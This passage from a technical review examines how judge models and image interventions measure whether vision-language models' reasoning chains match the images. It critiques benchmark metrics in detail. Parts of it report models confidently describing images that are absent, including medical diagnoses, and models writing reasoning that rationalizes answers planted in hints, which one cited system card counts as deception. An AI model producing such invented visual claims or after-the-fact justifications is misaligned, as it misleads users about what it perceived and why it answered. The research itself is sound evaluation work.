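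The judges were more than 80% accurate when the altered response contained both faulty perception and faulty reasoning. Their accuracy fell by more than 10% when only the perception was wrong, which is the type of error UPR is meant to count. The main results cover judges with 7 billion parameters. The researchers built their own judge by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B further, which more than halved its error rate, to 14.3%.

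Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 judges, including much stronger ones, by removing the evidence. Each judge scored a response from 1 to 10, first with the right image and then with a black or unrelated one. If $y$ is the first score and $\hat{y}$ the second, their Bias-Deviation is the average of

$$\frac{\max(y-\hat{y},\,0)}{y-1}$$

over responses whose first score was above 1. It is 0 if the score never falls and 1 if it always falls to the minimum.

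| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (with thinking) | 0.680 | 0.959 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.622 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.208 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B barely lowered its scores for a black image, although its ICC for unfaithful steps almost matched Claude 4 Sonnet's. The two tasks differ. Giving one overall score requires less attention to detail than labeling each sentence, and only the UPR prompt asks the judge to describe the image. The judge may also have found many unfaithful steps from the text alone, for instance where a chain contradicted itself. Running it on the 300 chains without their images would show how much of the 0.66 ICC depends on the images, but Uppaal and colleagues report no such baseline.

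Some evaluations deliberately withhold the image from the judge. The judge in *MM-THEBench* (2026) labels perception and reasoning steps from the chain's text alone, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

### Shared blind spots

A judge may also miss an error because it misreads the image in the same way as the model that wrote the chain. The risk is greatest when the two models are related, for example if Qwen2.5-VL-72B judges a model trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Using Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge, as Uppaal and colleagues do for their main results, reduces this risk, but models from different developers can still misread the same images.

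*MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It contains 1,997 reasoning chains, each with a single error planted by GPT-5, and human experts checked the chains. Twelve models had to classify each error as one of perception, knowledge, reasoning or question comprehension. In a harder version, the models could also answer that there was no error. Several models then each answered the original questions for 200 chains whose errors they had classified correctly and 200 whose errors they had not. All figures in the table are percentages.

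| Model | Correct diagnosis | Correct diagnosis, "no error" allowed | Accuracy on questions with diagnosed errors | Accuracy on questions with misdiagnosed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.7 | 61.4 | 85.5 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.3 | 58.5 | 87.0 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 43.0 | 36.9 | 80.5 | 71.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5 | 18.1 | 75.0 | 72.5 |

Human experts diagnosed between 76.2% and 89.5% of the errors. Models were worse at diagnosing errors on questions they could not answer, so a judge is probably least reliable where the judged model is also most likely to fail. The diagnosis score is stricter than UPR requires, because a model that detects an error but misclassifies it gets no credit. Only 636 of the errors concerned perception.

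Every chain in *MMErroR* contains an error, so it cannot measure false alarms. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs each clean chain with a version that reaches the same right answer through a planted error, and the judge must prefer the clean one. This is close to the task behind UPR, but a forced choice doesn't show how often a judge would flag a clean chain shown alone.

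Agreement between judges is a poor substitute for human labels, because judges with the same blind spots would also agree. In *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), a study of satellite and aerial images, two of the judges agreed with labels derived from the other judges more than 90% of the time, but the researchers checked only a random subset against human annotators. Uppaal and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label steps that Claude 4 Sonnet had already labelled. The F1 score for unfaithful steps was 97.8%, although both models agreed only moderately with humans.

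Combining judges would correct some of their mistakes but not the ones they share. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested three judges on text-only chains, and all three caught 79.8% of the planted errors. GPT-4.1 was the only judge to miss another 40, so a majority vote would have caught those. The judges also found the approximate region of an error more often than the exact step, which matters for a measure that labels steps individually.

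The best validation results come from an easier task, in which the judge gives each description a single label and does not have to separate perception from inference. In *VRIQ* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled whether descriptions of visual puzzles correctly identified the objects, layout and answer options. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 92.8% of 1,045 descriptions, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86. The descriptions came from five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agreement was above 91% for both, so the judge could assess models newer than itself.

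### Which steps count, and how much

Many sentences combine perception with inference. The last sentence about the two solutions concludes that A is the answer "since" it has more particles, which repeats a claim about the image. This sentence is labeled as inference in the published example, so one of the two perception steps is unfaithful, a rate of 50%. If a judge labeled it as perception, the rate would be 33% or 67%, depending on whether the judge accepted the claim. A false visual claim doesn't count toward the rate if the judge labels the sentence containing it as inference.

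UPR also gives every false perception step the same weight. If the chain about the bicycle had misreported the colour of the rider's jacket, this would count as much as the mistake about the bicycle, though the user asked only about the bicycle and the cars. When Uppaal and colleagues prompt the judge to detect steps for rewriting, they instruct it to ignore errors that are irrelevant to the question. A step can therefore count as unfaithful in UPR without being flagged for rewriting.

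*Faithful-MR1* suggests that the difference could be large. On 788 geometry and other maths problems that could be solved only from the image, the reasoning-trained model Vision-SR1-7B stated 74.6% of the required visual facts but used only 49.4% of those correctly in its derivation. For Vision-R1-7B, the figures were 70.2% and 54.3%. These figures cover only true facts, and false claims may behave differently, but a chain can evidently contain many visual claims that the solution does not use. UPR describes only the finished text, so it cannot show which steps affect the answer.

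### Judge and object check on the yellow bicycle

The two methods give nearly opposite results for the reasoning chain about the yellow bicycle from Li, Xu and colleagues. The table shows the labels an accurate judge should give under the UPR prompt and the scores FaithEvi would give if its object checks succeed. As before, the statements about the bus and the rider's clothes are assumed to be true.

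| Step | Judge's type | Judge's verdict | FaithEvi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bicycle is yellow | Perception | Unfaithful | 1 |
| No cars, only a yellow bus and a person riding a bicycle | Perception | Unfaithful | 1 |
| What the bus appears to be, given its design and size | Perception or inference | Faithful or no label | 1 |
| The rider is wearing a jacket and jeans | Perception | Faithful | 1 |

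UPR is 50% if the judge labels the third step as perception and 67% if it labels that step as inference, while $F_{\text{chain}}$ is a perfect 1. The judge is the better measure here because it catches both errors. It loses some detail by giving the second step a single label, since that step makes a false claim about cars and true claims about the bus and the rider.

This advantage depends on the judge reading the photograph correctly. If the nearby bus also led the judge to label the bicycle yellow, it would accept the first step and UPR would fall to 25% or 33%. Like $F_{\text{chain}}$, UPR would not penalise a chain for leaving out the cars.

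Uppaal and colleagues tried to combine the approaches by giving the judge GroundingDINO's bounding boxes for objects named in the question. They dropped the idea because object extraction and detection were both poor and the coordinates rarely helped. Zhou and colleagues use object detectors and fixed rules where these suffice and leave ambiguous cases to a judge model. For the bicycle photograph, a detector could count the cars and a judge could check the colour.

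## Testing a model by changing the image or the question

FaithEvi and the Unfaithful Perception Rate compare a finished reasoning chain with the image, so they can measure only perceptual faithfulness. A chain can get a perfect score on both and still have no effect on the answer. For example, a model might correctly write that a bicycle is black but would have answered "black" from a language prior anyway.

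To detect such a chain, an experimenter has to change the input and check whether the chain and the answer change accordingly. The experimenter can alter or remove the evidence, swap in a different image, or keep the image and reverse the question.

### What an intervention can show

If the experimenter repaints the black bicycle red and asks for its colour again, there are four main outcomes.

| New chain | New answer | Perception step | Did the answer come from the chain? |
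|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | True | Possibly. The answer depends on the colour, but the chain may be only a justification. |
| Red | Black | True | No, because the answer contradicts the chain. |
| Black | Black | False | Possibly. A language prior may have produced the chain, the answer or both. |
| Black | Red | False | No, because the colour reached the answer by another route. |

Changing the image can therefore show that a chain is behaviourally unfaithful, but it cannot confirm that a chain is faithful. In the first row, the new colour may have affected the chain and the answer separately. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to leave the photograph unchanged, change "black" to "red" in the written chain and let the model continue. If the answer became "red", the chain would have influenced it. The tests in *SPD-Faith Bench*, VFaith and the missing-image studies change the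 image or the question, but not the chain.

Models also usually pick their words partly at random, so an answer can change even when the image and the question stay the same. A careful experiment repeats the unchanged question to measure how often this happens.

### Asking the question in reverse

*SPD-Faith Bench* contains 3,000 pairs of photographs, made by editing MSCOCO images. Each edit recolours, removes or moves an object. A language model proposed the edits, and human annotators rejected pairs with visible flaws and described the differences in the rest. Of the 3,000 pairs, 2,000 have one difference (200 easy, 1,000 medium and 800 hard) and 1,000 have two to five. Language priors are little help in finding the differences, because general knowledge about streets, for example, doesn't reveal which car changed colour.

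For the pairs with one difference, the researchers asked 12 models "Are the two pictures the same?" and, separately, "Are the two pictures different?" Answering yes to both is a contradiction. In one example, a model answered that two pictures of a lunch box were the same, then that they were different because a container of dip had replaced the banana. The table shows the contradiction rate, which is the percentage of pairs with such a conflict, for eight of the models.

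| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0 | 14.6 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.5 | 21.9 | 27.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.5 | 30.1 | 37.5 |
| GLM-4.5V | 8.0 | 18.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 10.5 | 15.2 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 19.0 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.0 | 11.3 | 12.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.5 | 29.7 | 12.5 |

The appendix repeats the hard-pair figures for Gemini and Claude but names older versions of both, so it is unclear which versions the researchers tested.

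The smaller models contradicted themselves less often on the hard pairs because they missed more of the differences, which is also how the researchers explain the result. All the pairs differ, so a model that called every pair "the same" would never contradict itself but would always be wrong. In the appendix, Qwen2.5-VL-7B called 76.0% of the easy pairs and 90.1% of the hard pairs the same. Subtracting its contradictions leaves at least 53.0% of easy pairs and 77.9% of hard pairs on which it was consistently wrong. For InternVL2.5-8B, these minimums are 54.0% and 85.9%.

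GPT-4o's contradictions rose from 5.0% to 22.8%. The researchers suggest that large models tend to agree with whatever the question implies when the visual evidence is weak. But the second question may also have prompted the model to look for a difference and find the real one. The contradiction rate doesn't distinguish between these cases because it doesn't measure whether the difference the model described was real.

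Each contradiction does show that one answer, "the same", was false. It also suggests that the question's wording affected the answer, although the reasoning chains in the published examples cite only what the pictures show. If the wording did affect the answer, leaving that out of the chain would be a failure of behavioural faithfulness. Some contradictions may instead be random variation, and the researchers don't report how often the model contradicts itself when asked the same question twice.

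### Two measures with the same abbreviation

The paper uses CR to abbreviate both the contradiction rate, for which lower values are better, and a consistency ratio, for which higher values are better. According to the appendix, the CR column in the table for pairs with several differences shows the consistency ratio. GLM-4.5V scores 87.7 on this measure and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 38.2.

To calculate the ratio, GPT-4o compares the specific differences named in a model's two answers and ignores the words "yes" and "no". A matching description counts as 1, a conflicting one as −1 and an unclear one as 0.5. The paper confuses the two measures when it discusses SAGE, its proposed remedy. It reports a reduction in the contradiction rate, but the table shows the consistency ratio of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rising from 38.2 to 43.8.

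The consistency ratio also depends on GPT-4o reading the answers correctly. In one published example, both answers mention only that a truck changed from blue to red, but GPT-4o credits them with two more matching claims, about a missing car and a green bus. Even if GPT-4o made no mistakes, a model could score well by inventing the same difference twice, so the ratio measures stability rather than perceptual faithfulness.

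### Noticing a difference and describing it

GLM-4.5V scored 92.5% on Difference Sensitivity and 58.3% on Difference Reasoning Faithfulness, the highest score of any model on both. The main text of the paper defines Difference Sensitivity as success in noticing that any difference exists. The appendix defines it differently, by how close the model's count $n$ comes to the true number of differences $m$:

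$$\text{DS} = \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{|n-m|}{m}\right)$$

This formula cannot have produced the published scores. It gives 1 for an exact count and at least 0 for any other, so a model's average score cannot be lower than its share of exact counts. Five of the 12 models have published scores below that share. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, has a Difference Sensitivity of 42.8% but counted correctly 65.0% of the time. The worked examples fit the definition in the main text, so 92.5% is best read as a detection rate.

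For Difference Reasoning Faithfulness, the researchers first ask the model how many differences there are. They then repeat its number back to it and ask it to find them. GPT-4o compares each description with the annotators' list:

$$\text{DRF} = \frac{\text{descriptions that match a real difference}}{\text{all descriptions the model gives}}$$

The researchers call the gap between the two scores "seeing but lying" and conclude that better perception alone would not close it. But noticing that two pictures differ is much easier than describing every difference. If three objects have changed and a model sees only one of them clearly, it can detect a difference and still describe the other two wrongly. Its Difference Reasoning Faithfulness would be 33%, even though what it wrote did not conflict with what it perceived. The prompt makes this worse by asking the model for as many differences as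 it first guessed.

Many of GLM-4.5V's errors seem to be about details. Of the object categories it reported as changed, 88.9% had changed, so a typical wrong description probably named the right kind of object but the wrong colour or type of edit. These errors could be failures of perception or of reasoning.

Despite its name, Difference Reasoning Faithfulness measures perceptual faithfulness, because it compares descriptions with known facts about the images. Like $F_{\text{chain}}$, it does not penalise omissions, but the researchers can also use the annotators' list to measure recall. GLM-4.5V reported only 57.2% of the changed categories. The three proprietary models reported 55% to 59% of the colour changes, but only 24% to 38% of the removals.

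DeepSeek-VL2 gave the correct number of differences most often, in 68.3% of pairs, but only 25.6% of its descriptions were correct, so many of its correct counts must have come with false descriptions. The model gave the count before it wrote the descriptions, so the descriptions cannot have produced the count. Even fully correct descriptions would not show how the model reached its number.

### Adding a hint to the question

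The same researchers changed the question text on four standard benchmarks. An "explicit hint" added a phrase such as "The answer is", and an "implicit hint" put the input into structured tags. GPT-4o's accuracy on MathVision, a set of visual maths problems, rose from 33.5% to 69.9% with the explicit hint and 83.2% with the implicit hint.

According to the paper, the tags add no new information, but its worked examples give the model a target answer. A gain of almost 50 points from formatting alone would also be extraordinary. If the hints contained the correct answers, the gains mostly show that models copy them.

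In those examples, the models misread values in the image and made arithmetic errors that led their chains to the supplied answer. If a model would have answered differently without the hint, this is strong evidence of behavioural unfaithfulness, because the chain presents a visual calculation as the reason for the answer. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

### Editing the detail that determines the answer

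In *VFaith*, Yu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) edited images so that a different answer to the same question became correct. They took questions from two existing benchmarks, M3CoT and MegaBench. Models wrote reasoning chains and marked the visual cues they used. Gemini 2.5 Pro then proposed a small change to one cue that would make another answer option correct. GPT-Image-1 made the edit, and people checked the result.

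In one example, the question is why the front of a train looks dirty, and the original answer is that nobody has washed it for some time. The edit adds streaks of water to the train and damp patches to the ground, which changes the answer to "The train was caught in a rainstorm." The paper gives the number of image pairs as 644, but its five categories add up to 664. The figure of 664 is probably right, because adding the 91 separate perception questions gives the stated total of 755.

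Yu and colleagues asked models to reason step by step about both versions of each image. Besides accuracy, they calculated a repeat ratio, which covers only questions that a model got right before the edit and wrong after it:

$$\text{Repeat ratio} = \frac{\text{questions on which the model kept its original answer}}{\text{questions right before the edit and wrong after it}}$$

The table gives their results for eight of the 17 models, as percentages. The fourth column shows the smallest share of pairs on which the model could have answered both versions correctly. It is not in the paper, and was calculated by adding the two accuracies and subtracting 100.

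| Model | Original images | Edited images | Both right, at least | Repeat ratio | Perception questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.0 | 82.8 | 71.8 | 86.4 | 41.8 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 85.4 | 78.5 | 63.9 | 87.5 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 75.6 | 57.1 | 87.0 | 36.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.6 | 72.9 | 48.5 | 72.9 | 37.4 |
| InternVL3-78B | 78.3 | 60.4 | 38.7 | 80.5 | 46.2 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 67.3 | 66.6 | 33.9 | 76.8 | 37.4 |
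| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 72.0 | 65.7 | 37.7 | 84.5 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.6 | 60.2 | 27.9 | 68.9 | 16.5 |

A small drop in accuracy after the edit, the measure Yu and colleagues emphasise, does not mean that a model relies on the image, because a model that guessed at random would have no drop. Kimi-VL's accuracy fell by less than 1 point and Gemini's by 6.2 points, yet Gemini must have changed its answer correctly on at least 71.8% of the pairs, compared with a minimum of 33.9% for Kimi-VL.

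The sum of the two accuracies is more informative. Because the edit changes the correct answer, a model that ignored the image could be right about at most one version of each pair, and its accuracies would be expected to add up to no more than 100%. All 17 models, including those with 7 billion parameters, had a sum of about 115% or higher, so they evidently used the images for some of their answers.

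When models failed on the edited image, they usually repeated their original answer. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the benchmark or relied on patterns from training. A model that didn't notice the edit would also repeat its answer. Some edits may not clearly change the correct answer, since a train with water streaks could still have gone unwashed for months. The researchers say that people solve the edited versions almost perfectly, but their results tables include no human scores.

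The perception questions use 91 edited images. The model sees four statements and has to select all the true ones, with no credit for a partly correct selection. Scores below 51% therefore understate how accurately models judge individual statements. A model that judged each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get all four right on about 41% of questions, which is close to Gemini's score. The test has no questions about the original images, so it cannot show whether the edits made perception harder.

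VLAA-Thinker, a reasoning-trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 31.9% on these 91 questions, compared with 16.5% for its base model. The sample is small, but the gain contrasts with the losses that Liu and colleagues found on perception benchmarks. Yu and colleagues attribute VLAA-Thinker's higher overall accuracy largely to memorised patterns because its repeat ratio also rose. Memorisation would not readily explain its better score on newly written questions about edited images.

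VFaith evaluates only answers, not the steps of a reasoning chain, so it cannot measure the chain's perceptual faithfulness. Its evidence on behavioural faithfulness is indirect. If a chain cites a cue and the answer stays the same when the cue changes, the cue probably did not determine the answer. If the answer changes, the chain may have produced it, or the image may have affected it directly.

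### Removing the image

The most drastic intervention is to remove the image and keep the question. Any description of what the image shows is then unsupported, so an evaluator can identify such descriptions without a judge model that might misread the image.

Asadi and colleagues built Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories that they gave to models with no image and no hint that one was missing. One example is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers counted a response as a mirage if it described visual details without expressing doubt or noting that it was making an assumption. All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions common in benchmark testing, the rate for most models was 90 to 100%.

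The invented details included car number plates and expiry dates. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named diseases more often overall, including urgent conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a similar test. OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and counted how often the model still attempted an answer, which OpenAI classes as deception. Some prompts had strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", and others were more lenient.

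| Output rules | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI attributes part of GPT-5.2's high rate to the strict rules, which do not let the model say that the image is missing. The results support this, but GPT-5.2 still answered more often than GPT-5.1 under lenient rules. GPT-5.1's rate was almost the same in both conditions, so strict rules do not force every model to answer. OpenAI reports that the overall deception rate in real ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2, so general honesty figures can improve while this failure gets worse.

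The rates from the two tests are not directly comparable because Phantom-0 counts only responses that contain a confident visual description, whereas OpenAI counts any attempted answer, even a bare number. A bare number is unsupported but contains no perception step to evaluate.

A model that describes an absent image clearly fails to be perceptually faithful. The description may still be behaviourally faithful, because the model could invent an image and then reason from it. GPT-5.1 was less accurate when Asadi and colleagues told it to guess, which is consistent with this, since the invented description may have helped it use clues in the question. The instruction could also have made the model more cautious, and the researchers say they did not identify the mechanism.

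Missing-image tests do not show what a model does when the image is present. To study that case, *Mirage Probes* tests whether a model's internal states predict a proxy label, which is based on comparing the model's answers with and without the image. The label is uncertain because a model that answers "black" in both conditions may have ignored the photograph, or it may have used the photograph and found support for the same answer.

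The same uncertainty affects B-Clean, a method that Asadi and colleagues propose for filtering benchmarks. It removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. On MicroVQA, which has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, this left 240. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% on the full set to 15.4% on those 240, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options.

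The method itself causes part of this fall. It keeps only questions that the model answered wrongly without the image, so a model that often repeats those answers will do worse than chance. It also discards questions that the model may have used the image to answer when the image was available. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

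Replacing the image with a different one is a harder test than removing it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* compares responses to the correct image, a blank one, and a different real image of the same kind. Its final test has 1,000 groups of questions from ten domains. A judge model compares each response with a caption of the image the tested model received, and the researchers checked the judge against 420 human labels.

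They also trained a model to decline when the image does not support an answer. After training, it no longer invented content for blank images, but it still did for some of the wrong images, and it sometimes declined when the image was correct. A model can pass the blank-image test by recognising that the picture is empty, but with a wrong image it has to check whether the picture contains the evidence the question requires.

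## How perceptual faithfulness and accuracy are related

If false perception steps lead to wrong answers, models should answer more questions correctly when their reasoning chains are more faithful to the image. Published results seem to differ on how strong this link is, partly because the studies measure different things.

### A worked example

The table shows an invented set of 100 reasoning chains. A chain counts as faithful if all its perception steps are true.

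| Invented data | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful chain | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Unfaithful chain | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| All chains | 74 | 26 | 100 |

Accuracy is 74% overall, 80% for the faithful chains and 60% for the unfaithful ones. The phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no properties, is

$$\phi = \frac{56 \times 12 - 14 \times 18}{\sqrt{70 \times 30 \times 74 \times 26}} \approx 0.21$$

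Phi is 0 when faithfulness and accuracy are unrelated, and 1 when every faithful chain is right and every unfaithful chain is wrong. Most people would call 0.21 a weak correlation, although here faithful chains are 20 points more accurate than unfaithful ones.

If the false steps caused the whole gap, correcting them all would raise the accuracy of the 30 unfaithful chains from 60% to 80%. That would add six right answers and bring overall accuracy to 80%.

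The gain would be smaller if hard images caused both the false steps and the wrong answers. Suppose the model is right on all 48 easy images but only half of the 52 hard ones. Its 70 faithful chains include 42 about easy images and 28 about hard ones, which gives 42 + 14 = 56 right answers. Its 30 unfaithful chains include 6 about easy images and 24 about hard ones, which gives 6 + 12 = 18. These totals match the table, but faithful chains are no more accurate than unfaithful ones about images of the same difficulty, so making every chain faithful would leave accuracy at 74%.

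Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by comparing chains that a model wrote on its own. They have to change the false steps and see whether the answers improve, as in the rewriting experiments in the next section.

Errors by the judge model can also make the link look weaker than it is. If a judge missed 20% of the unfaithful chains and wrongly flagged 10% of the faithful ones, whether or not their answers were right, phi would fall from 0.21 to 0.14. A judge that was more lenient towards chains with right answers would make the link look stronger.

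### Why the two can come apart

A right answer can follow a false perception step for several reasons. The step may be irrelevant, as when the model gets the colour of the rider's jacket wrong but the user asked only about the bicycle. Two errors may cancel out, as when a model counts a bus as a car and misses a real car. The answer may also not depend on the reasoning chain, for example if a language prior produced "black" regardless of what the chain said about the bicycle's colour.

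A model can also answer a multiple-choice question correctly after unfaithful reasoning. With four options, random guessing would give 7 or 8 right answers for the 30 unfaithful chains. The options can also lead a model to correct an error. For example, a model that counts six cars instead of five may choose "five" because "six" is not listed.

Correcting a false step would not change the answer if the step was irrelevant or the model did not use its reasoning chain to reach the answer. It could help if the model was guessing, because the corrected step would give it evidence for its choice.

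A chain with only true perception steps can still lead to a wrong answer because of a bad inference, such as adding one car on the left to one on the right and getting three. It can also do so because the model lacks knowledge, such as when it describes a leaf accurately but doesn't know which tree the leaf comes from. In the analysis by Tian and colleagues described earlier, faulty logic accounted for a third of Vision-R1's wrong answers.

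A third possibility is that the chain leaves out a necessary detail. If a model mentions only one of two cars and answers "one", its perception step may be true but incomplete. Neither $F_{\text{chain}}$ nor the Unfaithful Perception Rate (UPR) penalises omissions, so this chain would count as faithful. If 6 of the 14 wrong answers in the first row of the invented table came from such omissions, moving them to the second row would raise phi from 0.21 to 0.41. A weak correlation can therefore result partly from how researchers define faithfulness.

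### Comparing whole models

Uppaal and colleagues report a "weak correspondence" between the faithfulness of reasoning chains and the correctness of final answers. They illustrate it with a figure and examples but give no correlation coefficient in the text. Their MMVP results for the four 7-billion-parameter models compared earlier allow a rough check.

| Model | UPR (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
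| OpenVLThinker | 11.8 | 50.7 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 8.4 | 35.0 |
| Ocean-R1 | 8.2 | 41.3 |
| MM-Eureka | 6.9 | 30.7 |

The model with the most false perception steps was the most accurate, and the one with the fewest was the least accurate. Across the four models, UPR and accuracy have a correlation of 0.94, whereas one would expect a negative correlation if faithfulness improved accuracy. However, four models are too few to establish a general pattern, and each accuracy figure has a margin of sampling error of ±5 to 6 points.

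The results for a single model on different benchmarks are just as irregular. ThinkLite-VL had a UPR of 22.0% and an accuracy of 55.3% on HallusionBench, compared with 13.4% and 78.7% on the perception questions of MMEvalPro. Here the higher UPR came with lower accuracy, as expected, but MMVP had both the lowest UPR and the lowest accuracy. Benchmarks differ in how much inference they require and how easy their answers are to guess, so these averages are weak evidence about whether a false step makes a wrong answer more likely.

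Comparing models' averages can also hide a strong link within each model. Suppose 60% of model A's chains are faithful, and it answers correctly 60% of the time when the chain is faithful and 40% when it is not. For model B, 75% of chains are faithful, and the accuracies are 35% and 15%. Faithful chains are 20 points more accurate in both models, yet overall accuracy is 52% for A and only 30% for B. A is better at something else, such as inference, which outweighs its lower rate of faithful chains.

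The results from Uppaal and colleagues therefore show that accuracy is a poor way to rank these models by faithfulness, but not that faithfulness has little effect on individual answers. Testing that would require measuring accuracy separately for faithful and unfaithful chains, ideally on questions of similar difficulty. RH-AUC can't be used for this because it compares accuracy on perception and reasoning questions and does not score the chain.

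### When the answer is itself a description

Fang and colleagues found that chains without hallucinations almost always lead to answers without hallucinations, which seems to contradict this weak correspondence. When the chain did contain a hallucination, the answers contained hallucinations more often than those of Qwen2.5-VL, which does not write such a chain.

Fang and colleagues scored both the chain and the answer with CHAIR, which checks whether a text names objects that are absent from the image, but they did not measure whether the answer was correct. For example, the wrong answer "Yellow and no cars" about the bicycle photograph would pass CHAIR because the photograph does contain cars. A correct answer can also contain a hallucination, as when the model rightly says that someone is riding a bicycle but also mentions a dog that is not there.

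Both findings could hold for the same chains. In the invented table, the answers from all 70 faithful chains could be free of hallucinations by CHAIR's standard, even though 14 of those answers are wrong.

A close link is also more likely when the answer is a description, because the answer then largely restates the chain, and an object missing from the chain is unlikely to appear in the answer. CHAIR also applies the same list of objects to both texts. If it misses an invented object in the chain, it will probably miss it in the answer too, which makes the two scores agree more closely.

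Ma and colleagues also studied this kind of outcome, and found that hallucination rates in reasoning chains and answers were correlated. These studies suggest that more faithful chains would make image descriptions more reliable, but they provide little evidence about how much accuracy would improve on questions that require counting, knowledge or inference.

### Rewarding right answers to medical questions

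Training can also move accuracy and use of the image in different directions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on medical images. One was the original model. The other two were trained further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, one on about 23,000 text-only medical questions and the other on questions with images from the PMC-VQA dataset.

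The models answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks: PathVQA, PMC-VQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. For each question, the researchers used the right image, a blank grey image and a "shuffled" image, which they describe as a random image from the same benchmark. Their Image Sensitivity is the share of questions on which the answer changes:

$$\text{IS} = P(a_{\text{real}} \neq a_{\text{shuffled}})$$

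Here $a_{\text{real}}$ is the answer with the right image and $a_{\text{shuffled}}$ the answer with the shuffled one. Their Hallucinated Visual Reasoning Rate (HVRR) is the share of all responses in which the chain makes a visual claim but the answer stays the same:

$$\text{HVRR} = P(\text{visual claim and } a_{\text{real}} = a_{\text{shuffled}})$$

A program identifies visual claims by looking for words such as "shows", "left" or "irregular" in statements that add information to the question. All figures in the table are percentages.

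| Measure | Original model | Trained on text | Trained with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.5 | 56.2 | 58.8 |
| Image Sensitivity | 48.2 | 50.0 | 39.8 |
| Responses with a visual claim | 68 | 74 | 70 |
| HVRR | 38 | 40 | 43 |
| Unchanged answers among responses with a visual claim | 54.5 | 53.4 | 60.9 |

Training with images raised accuracy by 2.3 points and lowered Image Sensitivity by 8.4. The accuracy gain is only nine more right answers out of 400. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same three researchers and two others, found that the gain was not statistically significant. Accuracy rose on PMC-VQA and VQA-RAD but fell on the other two benchmarks. The drop in Image Sensitivity is harder to attribute to chance, at about 2.4 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent samples.

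PMC-VQA offers the clearest evidence that the model learned to answer from the text. Training on that dataset raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 57% with the right image, but from 25% to 44% with a shuffled one. Some of what it learned evidently did not depend on having the right image.

The follow-up also tested the models without any image. The image-trained model still answered 54.8% of the questions correctly, 4 points fewer than with the right image, while the original model fell from 56.5% to 34.5%. This difference may exaggerate the effect of training, since the original model might have declined to answer more often. With a blank image, the scores were much closer, at 46.3% for the image-trained model and 43.5% for the original.

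### What the two medical measures can show

A model can use an image and still give the same answer when the image is swapped, because two images can have the same correct answer. The medical researchers therefore go too far when they conclude from an Image Sensitivity of 39.8% that the other 60.2% of answers "ignore image content entirely". If the question is "Is the liver normal?" and half the scans show a normal liver, a perfect model would keep its answer for about half of the random swaps. A model that chose "yes" or "no" at random would also keep its answer about half the time, so we can't tell these two models apart by Image Sensitivity alone.

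Zafar and colleagues also calculate a Visual Reliance Score, which is accuracy with the correct image minus accuracy with the shuffled one. On VQA-RAD, training with images raised this score from 9 to 17 points but lowered Image Sensitivity from 43% to 29%. A likely explanation is that the image changed the model's answers less often but helped more when it did. Zafar and colleagues suggest that better text shortcuts could explain the higher score, but this seems less likely because a shortcut based only on the text would produce the same answer with both images and add nothing to the difference.

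It is also unclear what the shuffled images were. The follow-up reports nearly identical figures but says the researchers cut each image into small patches and rearranged them. It also reverses the definition of Image Sensitivity, counting the answers that stay the same. If the shuffled images were rearranged patches, a model could keep its answer without ignoring the image, because it could still recognise the tissue's texture.

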